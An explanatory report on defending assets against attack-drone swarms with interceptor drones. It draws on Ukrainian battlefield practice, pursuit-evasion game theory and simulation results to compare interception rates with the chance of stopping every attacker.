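# Defending against drone swarms with autonomous interceptors

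## Attack drones, interceptors and the steps of an engagement

An attack drone is an uncrewed aircraft that flies to a target and hits it, usually destroying itself. An interceptor is a drone designed to destroy or catch other drones in flight. An interceptor swarm is a group of small, cheap interceptors that coordinate to stop attack drones before any of them reaches the protected asset, which is the place, vehicle or ship being defended. A leaker is an attack drone that gets past the whole defence.

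Most practical experience with interceptor drones comes from the war between Russia and Ukraine. Ukrainian pilots began by ramming Russian reconnaissance drones with ordinary quadcopters, and Ukraine now has a layer of air defence built on purpose-made interceptors. The United States sent its own interceptors to the Middle East during the 2026 Iran war.

### Attack drones

The smallest attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) quadcopters, four-rotor aircraft whose pilots watch video from the onboard camera, usually through goggles. Militarnyi's *From FPV Drones to Ballistic Missiles*, a 2026 report on a press meeting with Ukraine's commander-in-chief, groups them with the Molniya, a small fixed-wing drone that Russian troops also use against positions, equipment and supplies near the front. Their range is short. Video links can degrade suddenly after a few kilometres, and most drone engagements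 in Ukraine happen well within 10 km, according to RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute. Defenders have little time to respond, because a quadcopter flying at a moderate 100 km/h covers 10 km in six minutes.

To attack targets deep inside Ukraine, Russia relies heavily on the Shahed, an Iranian propeller drone with a triangular wing and a piston engine, and on the Geran, its Russian-built version. Early models flew at about 185 km/h. Most follow predictable routes without manoeuvring and are large enough to show up well on radar (Ukrainska Pravda, *Hunting Shahed and Orlan UAVs*, 2026). Both traits help defenders, but less than they used to. Russian crews used to fly Shaheds above 500 metres but now sometimes fly them at 100 metres, where trees and hills hide them. Some Shaheds also have a rear-facing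 camera and turn to evade an interceptor when the camera detects one.

Russia's jet-powered Geran-4 has been in combat since May 2026, and Ukrainian military intelligence regards it as a direct response to the success of interceptors, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Ukraine’s defence intelligence details Russia’s new Geran-4 jet-powered strike drone*. It flies at 500 to 600 km/h. The Geran-5 also reaches 600 km/h, and UNITED24 Media's *Geran-5* describes it as working much like a miniature cruise missile. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia’s first Shaheds flew at about 185 km/h*, reports a lawmaker's estimate that the newest jet type may reach 1,000 km/h, which is best treated as an upper bound for now. If drone speeds keep rising, stopping some drones will be much the same task as stopping cruise missiles.

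Decoys fly alongside all of these. The best known is the Gerbera, and a defender who cannot tell one from a Shahed has to use an interceptor on it. Real attack drones can play a similar role. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike* (Kaushal and Cranny-Evans, 2026) describes Gerans that fly ahead as pathfinders, forcing Ukrainian radars to switch on and reveal their positions.

### Interceptors and the defences around them

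Ukraine relies mainly on multicopter interceptors. The best known is the Sting, a bullet-shaped drone with four rotors that a pilot flies by camera. It reaches about 340 km/h, and the fastest multicopters reach 350 or even 400 km/h. A crew can launch one within a minute of setting it on its pad, and several dozen can take off in a short time. Their weakness is the battery, which may not have enough charge left for a second pass after a miss. Landing a multicopter with explosives on board is also dangerous.

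Fixed-wing interceptors can stay in the air longer but fly more slowly. The catapult-launched type that Ukrainska Pravda's reporters saw can fly for more than an hour, and one unit flew a single airframe 50 times, landing it whenever it found no target. But it needs about 15 minutes of preparation and flies at only 160 to 180 km/h, slower than a Shahed. Crews use such aircraft mainly against slow reconnaissance drones.

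Merops, an American system that fits in the bed of a pickup truck, launches Surveyor, a propeller-driven drone that flies at up to about 280 km/h. A person can fly Surveyor, or it can home in on heat, radio emissions or radar returns when jamming cuts its links. If it misses, it comes down by parachute and can be reused. The Russian Yolka is a 1.3-kilogram handheld drone with no warhead and a range of about 3 km. According to Russian media, a soldier launches it towards the target and onboard sensors steer it into a collision. Some interceptors throw a net over the target's propellers. TechRadar's *A Ukrainian aircraft is now hunting Russian kamikaze drones with jet power* reports that Ukraine has also fielded a jet interceptor, the Alexa Spatium, which flies home if it misses.

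These speeds are a problem against the Geran, because an interceptor slower than its target cannot catch it from behind and has to start out ahead. Top speeds are a little misleading, though. Militarnyi's *Upgraded ZIRKA Interceptor Drone Destroys Geran-5 at 400 km/h* (2026) describes an interceptor chasing down a Geran-5 at roughly two-thirds of the jet's advertised maximum speed.

Interceptors are one of several layers of defence, and Pettyjohn and Campbell (2025) assess the strengths and weaknesses of each in *Countering the Swarm*, a study from a Washington think tank. Jamming cuts a drone's radio link or satellite navigation, but it does little against a drone that needs neither. UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine’s Electronic Warfare Defenses Can’t Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones* cites a Ukrainian adviser who says that two jamming zones over Kyiv block Shaheds that depend on GPS or radio,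 while autonomous ones still get through. Guns are plentiful but short-ranged. Missiles reach furthest but are scarce and expensive. Lasers need no ammunition, but they must stay aimed at one drone at a time and work less well in bad weather. High-power microwaves can disable many small drones at once, but only within a few kilometres. Fighter aircraft can meet a threat hundreds of kilometres out, and Ukraine sends F-16s against jet-powered drones, but commanders may want the aircraft elsewhere. Pettyjohn and Campbell think the main advantage of interceptors is that they can launch early and loiter until the threat arrives. Ukrainian practice is nearly the opposite, because short flight times tie crews to positions close to the Shaheds' routes and even fixed-wing interceptors cannot keep up a constant patrol.

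### One engagement, in order

Shooting down a drone takes a series of steps, and defenders usually have only minutes to complete them all. The table lists the steps as Ukrainian crews mostly carry them out in 2026.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar echoes, engine noise, radio signals, images | An alert and a rough position | Machine |
| Track | Repeated detections | Position, height, course and speed | Machine |
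| Identify | The track, known signatures, sometimes a camera view | Friend or foe, and the type of drone | Person, with machine help |
| Assign | Hostile tracks and a list of ready crews | A target for each crew | Person |
| Launch | An order and a prepared interceptor | An interceptor in the air | Person |
| Midcourse guidance | Radar positions of both aircraft | The target in view of the interceptor's camera | Person |
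| Terminal guidance | The camera picture | A collision, or an explosion beside the target | Person, increasingly machine |
| Check the result | Last images, radar track | Destroyed, damaged or still flying | Person |
| Try again | The result, and the time and interceptors left | A new assignment, or a leaker | Person |

Detection determines how much time is left for the other steps, and Pettyjohn and Campbell say it is often the most difficult one. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Sends Hundreds of Drones and Missiles at Ukraine a Day* gives ranges of 300 to 400 km for a radar on an aircraft at 6,000 metres, up to 100 km for a large ground radar and 10 to 35 km for a smaller one. The curve of the Earth hides low-flying drones from ground radars. To fill the gaps, Ukraine has fixed microphones to mobile phone towers to pick up the sound of the Shahed's engine. Soldiers also carry detectors for drone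 radio signals, but these are useless against a drone that flies a stored route and transmits nothing. An early Shahed first detected 35 km away arrives in about eleven minutes, and a Geran-5 at full speed arrives in three and a half.

Tracking then combines separate detections into a record of the target's movement. Crews need radars that measure height as well as distance and bearing. The same radar must also follow the interceptor, because the crew has to bring it to the target before the interceptor's battery runs out or the radar loses the target. Near the front, overlapping radars interfere with one another.

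Identifying aircraft is difficult. A Ukrainian company commander told Ukrainska Pravda that radar shows at once whether an incoming drone has a jet engine or a propeller, but not whether it carries extra weapons such as an air-to-air missile. Crews may also attack their own side's aircraft by mistake. Bower and Martire (2026), two American soldiers who took a Ukrainian interceptor course, write in *Interceptor Training and Employment* that recognizing friendly aircraft is a serious difficulty once several crews cover the same sky.

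Assignment is the decision about which interceptor goes after which attack drone. For now, it depends largely on each crew's location and on discussion between units. Each crew works in a zone tied to one radar. Data from dozens of radars flows to situation centres, where representatives of the different units decide together which crews and weapons to use.

Crews are small, typically a pilot, a navigator, a technician who readies the drone and an engineer. Reuters' *Inside Ukraine's drive to defeat the dreaded Shahed drone* (2026) describes one of about a thousand such crews, four soldiers in the back of a van watching red and yellow dots on a screen. In September, crews in training still had three or four members (LB.ua, 2026). Crews take up position before the attack arrives and can wait a long time. A pilot in ArmyInform's *10 minutes to intercept* (2026) describes an overnight shift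 in temperatures as low as minus eleven, then a launch when the Shahed was almost overhead and a hit on the first attempt. Launching a multicopter takes about 30 seconds, one crew told UNITED24 Media.

Midcourse guidance means steering the interceptor close to its target. The pilot cannot yet see the target, so the navigator reads the radar picture and talks the pilot towards it. Bower and Martire think the navigator should ideally be the more experienced of the two. They also report that, with the equipment they trained on, only six to eight drones could work in one area before radio congestion became a serious problem.

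Terminal guidance begins when the target appears on the interceptor's camera and covers the last moments before contact. The pilot tries to hit the warhead so that it explodes in the air. If the impact only knocks the Shahed off course, it may fall on a house and detonate there. For the same reason, crews sometimes let a drone pass a populated area before they attack it, which leaves less of its route where they can intercept it.

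This is also the first step being automated. Defence Blog's *Ukraine crosses new line* argues that hand-flying limits how many drones one operator can stop in a mass attack. Software that handles the final approach would let one person manage several interceptions. In June 2026 Ukraine's defence minister announced that an interceptor had destroyed a Shahed with 95% of the process automated. According to Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026), the operator clicks on the target, the interceptor flies out, and onboard software recognises the Shahed and steers the interceptor towards it.

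Two months earlier, Bower and Martire had dismissed push-button interception as "economically and operationally divorced from reality". The trial showed that it can work in combat. But they objected mainly to expensive radars, cameras and computing, and to software that fails in poor conditions, and one success over Kharkiv region does not resolve either objection.

The crew checks the result using the interceptor's last pictures and the radar track. After a miss, a fixed-wing interceptor may make another pass. A multicopter crew generally has to launch another interceptor or, if the target has already flown past them, leave the next attempt to a crew further along its route.

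### What counts as a swarm

In this report, a swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another in flight, though people often use the word for any large number of drones in the air. A rough test is whether removing one drone changes what the others do. Chinese drone light shows are not swarms by this test, because each drone follows a stored script. A group of drones that one operator directs through planning software is not quite a swarm either. According to RUSI, this is mostly what the technology offers today, and swarms have not appeared on any meaningful scale on Ukraine's battlefields.

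Russian attacks are mostly many drones launched together in a pattern that planners set beforehand, so the drones don't need to coordinate with each other. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans find that the most common pattern is a missile strike followed by a string of drones into the same area, 3.6 on average in 2024 and seven in 2026, with four to eight days between pulses.

Some Shaheds now form radio networks in the air, send video back to Russia and take commands from a distant operator, according to a Ukrainian officer in CSIS's *Adapting Under Fire*, a discussion at a Washington think tank. The commander who spoke to Ukrainska Pravda confirms that such drones exist but says they are a fairly small share and most still fly pre-programmed missions. Even the networked ones seem to use their links mainly to reach a human controller rather than to adjust to one another.

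Each interceptor usually has its own pilot, and people in vans and situation centres coordinate with one another, so the defence is no more a swarm than the attack is. In 2026, the usual engagement is between a pre-planned salvo and many separately flown interceptors. Defences whose drones divide the work among themselves are still mostly limited to models, simulations and trials.

It is not obvious that guarding an asset with coordinated interceptors poses any new kind of problem. Missile defence already follows the same steps, from detection to a second attempt. An attacking swarm already has to divide targets among its members, and two swarms fighting each other already have to deal with an opponent that reacts.

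## Guarding a target as a pursuit game

Rufus Isaacs, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, began to study pursuit as a game in the 1950s. In his best-known problem, which The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem* traces to a 1951 paper, a driver tries to run over a pedestrian in an empty parking lot. The car is faster, but the pedestrian can turn more tightly and must avoid being hit until rescue comes. This is a game of plain pursuit, in which the evader tries only to delay capture. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (2020) describes a game with two pursuers and one evader, where the evader likewise runs to the point that delays capture the longest.

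Isaacs also posed a target-guarding problem, which is much closer to air defence. One player tries to reach a fixed area and the other tries to catch it first. Such problems are now called target-defence games. The defender only has to reach some point on the attacker's path before the attacker does, so it doesn't need to chase. An attack drone wins if it blows itself up on the protected asset and loses if it dodges every interceptor until its fuel runs out, so survival has no value in itself. Destroying an interceptor helps the attacker only if it clears a way through, which also makes the game different from a battle between two swarms.

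Lee (2021), in *Optimal Strategies for Guarding a Compact and Convex Target Set*, follows Isaacs in splitting the game into a game of kind, which determines who wins, and a game of degree, which determines the margin. The margin is usually measured as the distance from the target to the point of capture. This distance matters a lot for drones. Destroying a Shahed 200 metres from a power station counts as a win, but the wreckage may still hit the station, and a miss at that range leaves no time for another attempt.

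### Which points the attacker can reach first

Isaacs gave both players the same speed and simple motion, meaning that each can fly at full speed in any direction and turn instantly. Venkatesan and Sinha restate his solution in *The Target Guarding Problem Revisited*. Each player can reach every point on its own side of the perpendicular bisector of the line joining them before the other can. If the whole target lies on the defender's side, the defender can win, and both players should head for the point on the bisector nearest the target. A player that strays from this course does worse against an opponent that keeps to it.

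With unequal speeds the dividing line bends into a circle. Put the interceptor at the origin with speed v and the attacker at distance d along the x-axis with speed a, and write k for the ratio a/v. The attacker is first at a point (x, y) if its distance to the point divided by a is smaller than the interceptor's distance divided by v. Squaring both sides gives

(x − d)² + y² < k²(x² + y²)

and, if the interceptor is faster, so that k is below 1, collecting terms gives

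(x − d/(1 − k²))² + y² < (kd/(1 − k²))².

This is the inside of a circle, called the Apollonius circle, with its centre at d/(1 − k²) and a radius of kd/(1 − k²). The point on the circle nearest to the interceptor is at distance d/(1 + k), where the two would meet if they flew straight at each other.

Take an attacker flying at 50 m/s, about the speed of an early Shahed, 10 km from the asset. An interceptor starts at the asset and flies at 75 m/s, slightly slower than the American Surveyor. Then k is 2/3, the centre of the circle is 18 km from the asset, and the radius is 12 km. The circle runs from 6 km to 30 km from the asset, so the nearest point that the attacker can reach first is 6 km out. Both aircraft would reach that point in 80 seconds.

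If the circle overlaps the target, the attacker wins by flying straight to the overlap. If there is no overlap, the interceptor wins, even though the attacker can keep changing course. *One Apollonius Circle is Enough for Many Pursuit-Evasion Games* (Dorothy, Maity and colleagues, 2021) proves this by enlarging the original circle by a small margin and giving the interceptor a steering rule that keeps the attacker inside the larger circle until capture. The rule combines two directions, one pointing at the attacker and one correcting for any drift in the circle's centre as the players move. It works against every manoeuvre by a slower attacker, however small the margin.

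Flying directly at the attacker doesn't give this guarantee. Suppose the asset is 10 km ahead of the 50 m/s attacker, and the 75 m/s interceptor starts 10 km off to the side, at right angles to the attacker's path. If the interceptor aims ahead of the attacker, it meets it after 179 seconds, 1.1 km short of the asset. If it always points at the attacker's current position, it needs 240 seconds to catch it, but the attacker hits the asset after 200.

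A defender guarding two targets can make a subtler mistake. In an example from Dorothy and colleagues, the defender always covers whichever target is in more danger. An attacker that flies up the middle makes the defender swing back and forth between the targets, and if the attacker has more than about 79% of the defender's speed, the gap between attacker and defender widens until the attacker can win. The paper's steering rule avoids this because it never jumps from one heading to another.

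They also show that the defender doesn't have to estimate the attacker's speed. It can calculate the lowest attacker speed at which the circle would touch the target, then fly as if the attacker were slightly slower than that. If the attacker is faster than assumed, no other strategy would have saved the target.

When the attacker is the faster aircraft, the circle surrounds the interceptor instead of the attacker. For a jet drone at 150 m/s, again 10 km out, k is 2 and the head-on meeting point falls to 3.3 km. The interceptor can arrive first only at points inside the circle, which has a radius of 6.7 km and its centre 3.3 km behind the asset.

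Venkatesan and Sinha show that the target isn't safe even though it lies inside this disc. A faster attacker escapes interception as long as it keeps its heading far enough off the direct line to the interceptor, which means 30 degrees if it flies twice as fast as the interceptor. It can fly around the interceptor and then turn toward the target. They conclude that the defender's best choice is to wait at the target, because the attacker then can't reach the target without also reaching the defender. Intercepting a drone full of explosives there offers little protection, because the drone is already at the target.

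The 3.3 km figure therefore depends on the drone flying roughly straight in. The geometry doesn't guarantee this, but it may be a fair assumption for Russian drones in 2026, since most Shaheds follow fixed routes and a drone that can't detect an interceptor can't steer away from it.

### The cost of a late launch

These numbers also assume that the interceptor takes off at the moment the attacker is 10 km away. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplayer Reach-Avoid Differential Games with Defender-Side Information Delay*, add a delay τ during which the defender stands still and the attacker flies freely. The attacker can then be first at every point where

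D − (v/a)A + vτ − r ≥ 0.

Here D and A are the distances from the point to the starting positions of the defender and the attacker, and r is the capture radius, the distance within which the defender can kill the attacker. The boundary of this region is an egg-shaped curve called a Cartesian oval. *Pursuit Winning Strategies for Reach-Avoid Games with Polygonal Obstacles* (2024) describes the same curve for a capture radius with no delay. The capture radius offsets the delay, but only slightly, since at 75 m/s a radius of 15 metres makes up for a delay of only 0.2 seconds.

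If one ignores the capture radius, a delay of τ moves the head-on meeting point in to (d − aτ)/(1 + k). In the example, each second of delay moves that point 30 metres closer to the target against the propeller drone and 50 metres closer against the jet.

| Delay before launch | Meeting point, 50 m/s drone | Meeting point, 150 m/s drone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0 km | 3.3 km |
| 30 seconds | 5.1 km | 1.8 km |
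| 60 seconds | 4.2 km | 0.3 km |

A Ukrainian crew needs about 30 seconds to launch a multicopter, and the jet arrives after 67 seconds. A catapult-launched interceptor that takes 15 minutes to prepare is useless here unless it is already in the air or the warning comes much earlier.

In the full model of Zhao and colleagues, the defender always sees the attacker where it was τ seconds ago. The model requires a capture radius larger than the distance the attacker flies in that time, because otherwise the defender could trail the attacker's old positions for ever. With a 15-metre capture radius and a 50 m/s attacker, the lag must be under 0.3 seconds. So the formula can describe a slow launch followed by good tracking, but not a radar picture that is several seconds old throughout the flight.

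### From one pair to many

Rusnak, an engineer at the Israeli arms company Rafael, turned the problem into a contest between teams. In *The Lady, the Bandits and the Body Guards* (Rusnak, 2005), bandits try to reach a lady while her bodyguards try to stop them. The bandits win if even one reaches her. Each guard can try to intercept a bandit only once, may fail, and is out of the game afterwards. These rules are a good description of an interceptor that rams its target.

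The bandits can also divide up roles, with some going for the lady while others block the guards. Each bandit's aim changes during the game, from escaping a guard to catching the lady. To handle this, Rusnak lists the plans each team could follow, solves a separate game for every combination, and then treats the choice of plan as another game. He works out only one combination in full, with two bandits, two guards and interception times fixed in advance. He concludes that the lady and her guards must coordinate, because the bandits can exploit any failure to do so.

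In this version the target can move, unlike Isaacs's fixed target, so it suits a ship or a convoy better than a power station. *Active Target Defense Differential Game with a Fast Defender* (2015) solves the case of one target, one attacker and one defender that is faster than the attacker. If the target starts closer to the attacker than to the defender, it must stay above a certain minimum speed to survive.

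Listing every plan soon becomes impractical. Ten interceptors can be paired with ten attackers in about 3.6 million ways, not counting plans in which two interceptors work together. The usual solution is to consider one interceptor and one attacker at a time, using the geometry above to determine whether that interceptor alone can guarantee a capture. The planner then chooses as many of the pairs with a guaranteed capture as possible without using any aircraft twice. This is a standard problem called maximum matching, which computers can solve quickly.

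Suppose interceptor 1 can stop either attacker A or attacker B, while interceptor 2 can stop only A. If interceptor 1 goes after A because A is closer, B gets through. Matching sends interceptor 1 to B and interceptor 2 to A, which stops both attackers.

The number of lines picked is a guaranteed minimum, and defenders can sometimes do better by working together. *Cooperative Team Strategies for Multi-player Perimeter-Defense Games* (Shishika, Paulos and Kumar, 2019) studies defenders that move along the edge of the target, at least as fast as the attackers. An attacker may be able to get past either of two neighbouring defenders alone but not past both together. If the defenders close in from both sides, the attacker comes within reach of one of them before it gets to the edge.

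If there is also a second attacker that either defender could stop alone, matching leaves out the first attacker and guarantees only one capture. But if both defenders close in on the first attacker, the second stays within reach of both of them the whole time, so one defender can capture the first attacker and the other can capture the second. An earlier method allowed for defenders working in pairs, but it missed this case, and its computing time could increase sharply with the number of players. The newer algorithm finds these combinations and stays fast.

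Whether a defence of this kind is the best possible depends on how many attackers can get through however well the defenders play. Shishika and colleagues look for stretches of the edge where more attackers can arrive than there are defenders to meet them. The surplus gets through whatever the defenders do. When the defenders outnumber the attackers and the starting positions meet a further condition, this surplus equals the number of attackers that the algorithm lets through, so neither side can do better. To their knowledge, this was the first proof of that kind for a pursuit game between teams.

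This result does not cover the case that worries air defenders most, in which the attackers outnumber the interceptors. It also counts a capture at the edge of the target as a full success.

In open space, where defenders can fly out to meet the attacker, teamwork against a single attacker is fairly simple. The attacker can safely reach only the points it can get to before any defender does, and Zhao and colleagues note that at most two of the defenders determine where the capture happens. With the steering rule from Dorothy and colleagues, each defender can fly without knowing where the others are. Several interceptors chasing one drone this way are not really a swarm, because coordination starts to matter only when there are several attackers to divide up. Allen (2026) simulates that case in *Game-Theoretic Drone Swarm Defense*.

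It also matters when the defenders are slow. Otte and Groß (2026), in *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder*, consider one fast attacker that flies along a closed boundary looking for a gap. Each of n defenders moves at speed v and blocks a stretch of width w. One defender runs alongside the attacker for as long as it can keep up, while the others run the opposite way to take over. The longest boundary they can hold is

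nw + (n − 1)w × 2v/(a − v).

For an attacker at 150 m/s and defenders at 75 m/s, this comes to (3n − 2)w. Ten defenders that each block 1 km can guard 28 km, compared with 10 km if they stood still. The gain shrinks as the attacker gets faster. It would probably also shrink with a second attacker on the far side, because the plan requires all the other defenders to move towards the first one.

### Attackers that arrive one after another

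A circle drawn at the start of one engagement does not account for the next. Suppose an interceptor flies out to the 6 km point in the east to meet a drone and is still flying afterwards, perhaps because it uses a net or because the drone was a decoy, when a second 50 m/s drone appears 10 km west of the asset. The interceptor can meet the second drone no further than 3.6 km from the asset. If the second drone is a 150 m/s jet, it reaches the asset in 67 seconds, while the interceptor needs 80 seconds to get back.

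*Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (Pourghorban, Dorothy and colleagues, 2022) models a long series of such engagements. One defender guards a round target against slower attackers that come one at a time. Each attacker appears at a random point on the edge of a detection zone as soon as the previous one has reached the target or met the defender. The attackers have short-range sensors and fly straight towards the centre until they detect the defender.

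An attacker's next move depends on its Apollonius circle. If the circle overlaps the target, the attacker flies into the target. If not, the defender will catch it wherever it goes, so its best move is to fly to the point on the circle farthest from the target. This draws the defender away and improves the next attacker's chances. With the settings in the main simulation, the defender ends each capture at almost twice the target's radius from the target's centre.

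The defender can catch an attacker from any direction if it starts at the centre, but from the ring where captures happen it can catch only those that appear within a certain angle, which happens with some probability p. If the next attacker is outside that angle, the defender should let it through and return to the centre, where it is certain to catch the one after. It then catches an average of 1/(1 − p) attackers in a row before letting one through, so in the long run it catches 1/(2 − p) of all attackers. That is 67% if p is 0.5 and 91% if p is 0.9. The average over 100 simulated runs of 200 attackers each was very close to the predicted value.

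More surprisingly, the defender should wait to engage until the attacker's circle just touches the target, because a capture there pulls the defender least far from the target. Real air defenders generally prefer to engage early so they have time for a second attempt. In the model, every contact is a kill, so second attempts are never needed. The advice to wait probably wouldn't hold if the defender had a realistic chance of missing. Letting one drone through to be ready for the next also makes sense only if the target can survive a hit.

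The effect should be weaker for interceptors that ram their targets, since a successful hit destroys the interceptor before it can be caught out of position. It returns whenever an interceptor misses or chases a decoy. The effect also depends on the attack drones detecting interceptors. In the model, an attacker without a sensor can't draw the defender away, so the rear-facing cameras on some Shaheds could do more than help those drones survive.

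In *Target Defense against Periodically Arriving Intruders* (Pourghorban and Maity, 2023), a new attacker appears at regular intervals, whether or not the last engagement is over, so several may be in the zone at once. The defender ignores those it can no longer catch, chooses among the rest and goes back towards the centre if none are left. The paper compares three rules for choosing and proves that the defender catches at least a certain share of attackers under one of them. The attackers don't coordinate their timing in either model, so an attack planner who deliberately sent drones from opposite sides would presumably do better than these results suggest.

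### Unknown positions and limited turning

Nearly all these results assume that the defender knows exactly where every attacker is, at least once the attacker enters the detection zone, and that contact means capture. They also assume that the defender is faster, except in the two cases above, and that all players can change direction instantly. The theory is not specific to drones. Dorothy and colleagues list missile defence and football tackling among its uses, and the circle is the same for a missile as for a quadcopter once the speeds are known.

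Exact positions are probably the most generous assumption at long range, because radar can lose low-flying drones. The assumption about turning matters mostly at short range. An interceptor flying at 75 m/s that can turn at three times the acceleration of gravity has a turning radius of about 190 metres, which hardly matters on a 6 km flight but matters a great deal after a miss. With simple motion, an interceptor that just misses a 50 m/s drone head-on could reverse and catch it at once. With a 190-metre turning radius, it needs about 8 seconds to turn around and another 18 to catch up, by which time the drone has covered 1.3 km, and a jet drone would have escaped.

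*Target Defense against Sequentially Arriving Intruders* (Pourghorban and Maity, 2025), a follow-up that reuses the earlier title, reworks the sequential game for aircraft with a minimum turning radius. The shortest route to a point is now an arc followed by a straight line, with a second arc at the end if the aircraft has to arrive on a particular heading. The points that an attacker can reach first no longer form a circle. Their shape depends on both aircraft's headings and has to be computed numerically.

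In this solution the defender meets each attacker head-on, so it has to be in the right place, at the right time and on the right heading. As soon as an attacker appears, the defender can calculate whether it can do this. If it can't, it lets the attacker through and repositions for the next one. An interceptor that can reach the meeting point in time may still have to let the attacker through because it would arrive on the wrong heading.

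## Stopping most attackers or stopping all of them

A defender trying to stop as many attackers as possible may let one drone through so that it can catch the next. A defender whose asset can't survive a hit has to stop every drone. For the first aim, the measure is the interception rate, which is the share of attack drones that the defence stops. For the second, it is the defence success rate, which is the share of attacks in which no drone gets through.

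A defence's interception rate can be very different from its defence success rate. In Allen's extreme case, a defence always stops 99 attackers out of 100. Its interception rate is 99%, but its defence success rate is zero because one attacker always gets through.

The number of misses usually varies from one attack to the next. If the defence stops each attacker with probability q, and one miss doesn't change the chance of another, the chance of stopping all N attackers is q to the power N.

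| Chance of stopping each attacker | No leaker among 10 | No leaker among 100 | Attackers per leaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | almost 0 | 5 |
| 90% | 35% | almost 0 | 10 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 20 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 100 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 1,000 |

The formula fails when misses have a common cause. Suppose a defence stops 98% of attackers on average and always faces groups of ten. If the radar misses drones independently of one another, the defence stops all ten in about 82% of attacks. If the radar instead fails completely in one attack out of fifty and works perfectly otherwise, the defence stops all ten in 98% of attacks. If only the interception rate q is known, the defence success rate against N attackers can be anywhere from 1 − N(1 − q), or 0 if that is negative, to q. For ten attackers and an interception rate of 80%, the range is 0 to 80%.

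The same arithmetic is standard in missile defence. Wilkening (1999), in *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness*, splits the chance of destroying a warhead into two factors. One is the chance t that the defence tracks the warhead and recognises it as a warhead. The other is the chance that at least one of n interceptors then hits it, each with probability k:

t × (1 − (1 − k)ⁿ)

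Extra interceptors improve only the second factor. If the defence tracks and recognises 95% of attack drones, it can't stop more than 95% of them, however many interceptors it launches. If its failures to track or recognise drones are independent, it has at most a 60% chance of stopping every drone in a group of ten.

### The Lincoln Laboratory simulation

Allen, of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American defence research centre, measured both rates in the same simulated attacks. Each trial has 8 to 12 attackers, 10 to 16 interceptors and 4 to 8 protected assets, with at least as many interceptors as attackers. The assets and interceptors start at random places in a square 10 km across, and the attackers start 5 to 10 km beyond one edge. Interceptors fly at 70 to 80 m/s and attackers at 45 to 55 m/s. A successful interception destroys both the interceptor and the attacker.

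Each attacker follows a script, has a fixed target and can't see the interceptors. In one version of the experiment, the attackers simply fly to their targets. In the other, they also make one to three sharp turns on the way, at times that the program draws before the trial begins.

Allen compares three kinds of tactics. Nearest-attacker tactics send each interceptor after the attacker closest to it. Coverage-aware tactics also consider distance, but value the first interceptor assigned to an attacker far more than the second. Game-theoretic tactics start from the same kind of assignment, then plan each flight as if the attackers would manoeuvre to avoid capture. Allen ran 1,000 trials for each version of the nearest-attacker tactics and 500 for the other two.

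| Tactics | Interception rate, no evasion | Defence success, no evasion | Interception rate, evasion | Defence success, evasion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest attacker | 82.8% | 15.7% | 80.2% | 14.6% |
| Coverage-aware | 99.0% | 95.8% | 99.0% | 94.6% |
| Game-theoretic | 99.1% | 96.6% | 99.1% | 96.8% |

Spreading the interceptors out raises the defence success rate against evasive attackers by 80 percentage points, and game theory adds another 2.2. Nearest-attacker tactics do badly even though there are always enough interceptors to cover every attacker, presumably because several interceptors chase the same drone and leave another unopposed.

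The percentages correspond to about 26 failures in the 500 evasive trials for coverage-aware tactics and about 15 for game-theoretic tactics. Allen describes this as closing 41% of the remaining gap to a perfect defence. Both tactics faced the same 500 random set-ups, which makes the comparison more reliable than one between two separate samples. Allen puts the probability that the game-theoretic tactics are really better at 99.9%. Without evasion, that probability is 85.8%, with about 20 failures for coverage-aware tactics and 16 for game-theoretic tactics.

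It is a little odd that game theory helps here, because the planner is designed for an opponent that responds to the interceptors, while the simulated attackers only make turns chosen in advance. The result is good evidence that such planning copes well with unpredictable turns. How well it would work against attackers that react is an open question, which Allen leaves to future work.

The misses may cluster in a few bad trials. If misses were independent, an interception rate of 80.2% against 8 to 12 attackers would stop every attacker in about 12% of trials. Allen found a slightly higher figure, 14.6%, which suggests some clustering, as would be expected when speeds and numbers differ between trials. But without evasion the predicted and actual figures are both about 16%, so the evidence for clustering is weak.

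For coverage-aware tactics, the gap between predicted and actual success looks larger. If misses are independent, the reported interception rate of 99.0% predicts a success rate of about 90%, but the actual rate was 94.6%. This difference is probably an artefact of how Allen averages the trials. He sorts them into a hundred equal bins first, and a perfect trial seems to count as 99.5%. The figures for assets hit also suggest that binning distorts the averages. Under game-theoretic tactics, the reported average is 1.1% of assets, but only 3.2% of trials failed and the worst of them lost a quarter of its assets, so the true average can't be above 0.8%. Correcting the interception rate for coverage-aware tactics to about 99.5% raises the predicted success rate to about 95%, almost exactly the actual rate. This suggests that only one drone got through in most of the failed trials.

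The simulation favours the defence in several ways. A central coordinator always knows where every drone is and can contact every interceptor. All the aircraft fly at the same height. An interceptor closing from directly behind at typical speeds scores a hit from about 75 metres away, while one approaching head-on must come within about 3 metres. Allen leaves out attackers faster than the interceptors because catching them requires head-on passes, which this hit rule can't represent realistically. The results therefore provide little evidence about jet drones and none about attacks that outnumber the defence.

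Perfect sensing may be the most important of these assumptions. In a different simulation, *Critical Infrastructure Defense Against Aerial Swarms Under Sensing Uncertainty* (2026) reports interception rates of 99.9% with exact information and 85.6% with uncertain detection, each over 5,000 runs. If misses are independent, the chance of stopping all ten attackers in a swarm of ten falls from 99% to 21%.

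### One fragile asset

The US Navy judges a ship's defences mainly by the "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that no missile in an attack hits the ship, according to *Integrated Ship Defense* (Prengaman, Wetzlar and Bailey, 2001). Missiles that decoys lure away count as stopped. The Navy counts any hit as a failure because one anti-ship missile can do unacceptable damage.

Prengaman and colleagues use the same power formula and conclude that a ship typically needs about a 99.5% chance of defeating each missile. They don't think any single weapon can do this at a practical cost. Three attempts, each with an 83% chance of success, would be enough if the misses were independent, so they recommend using several kinds of weapon and sensor that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

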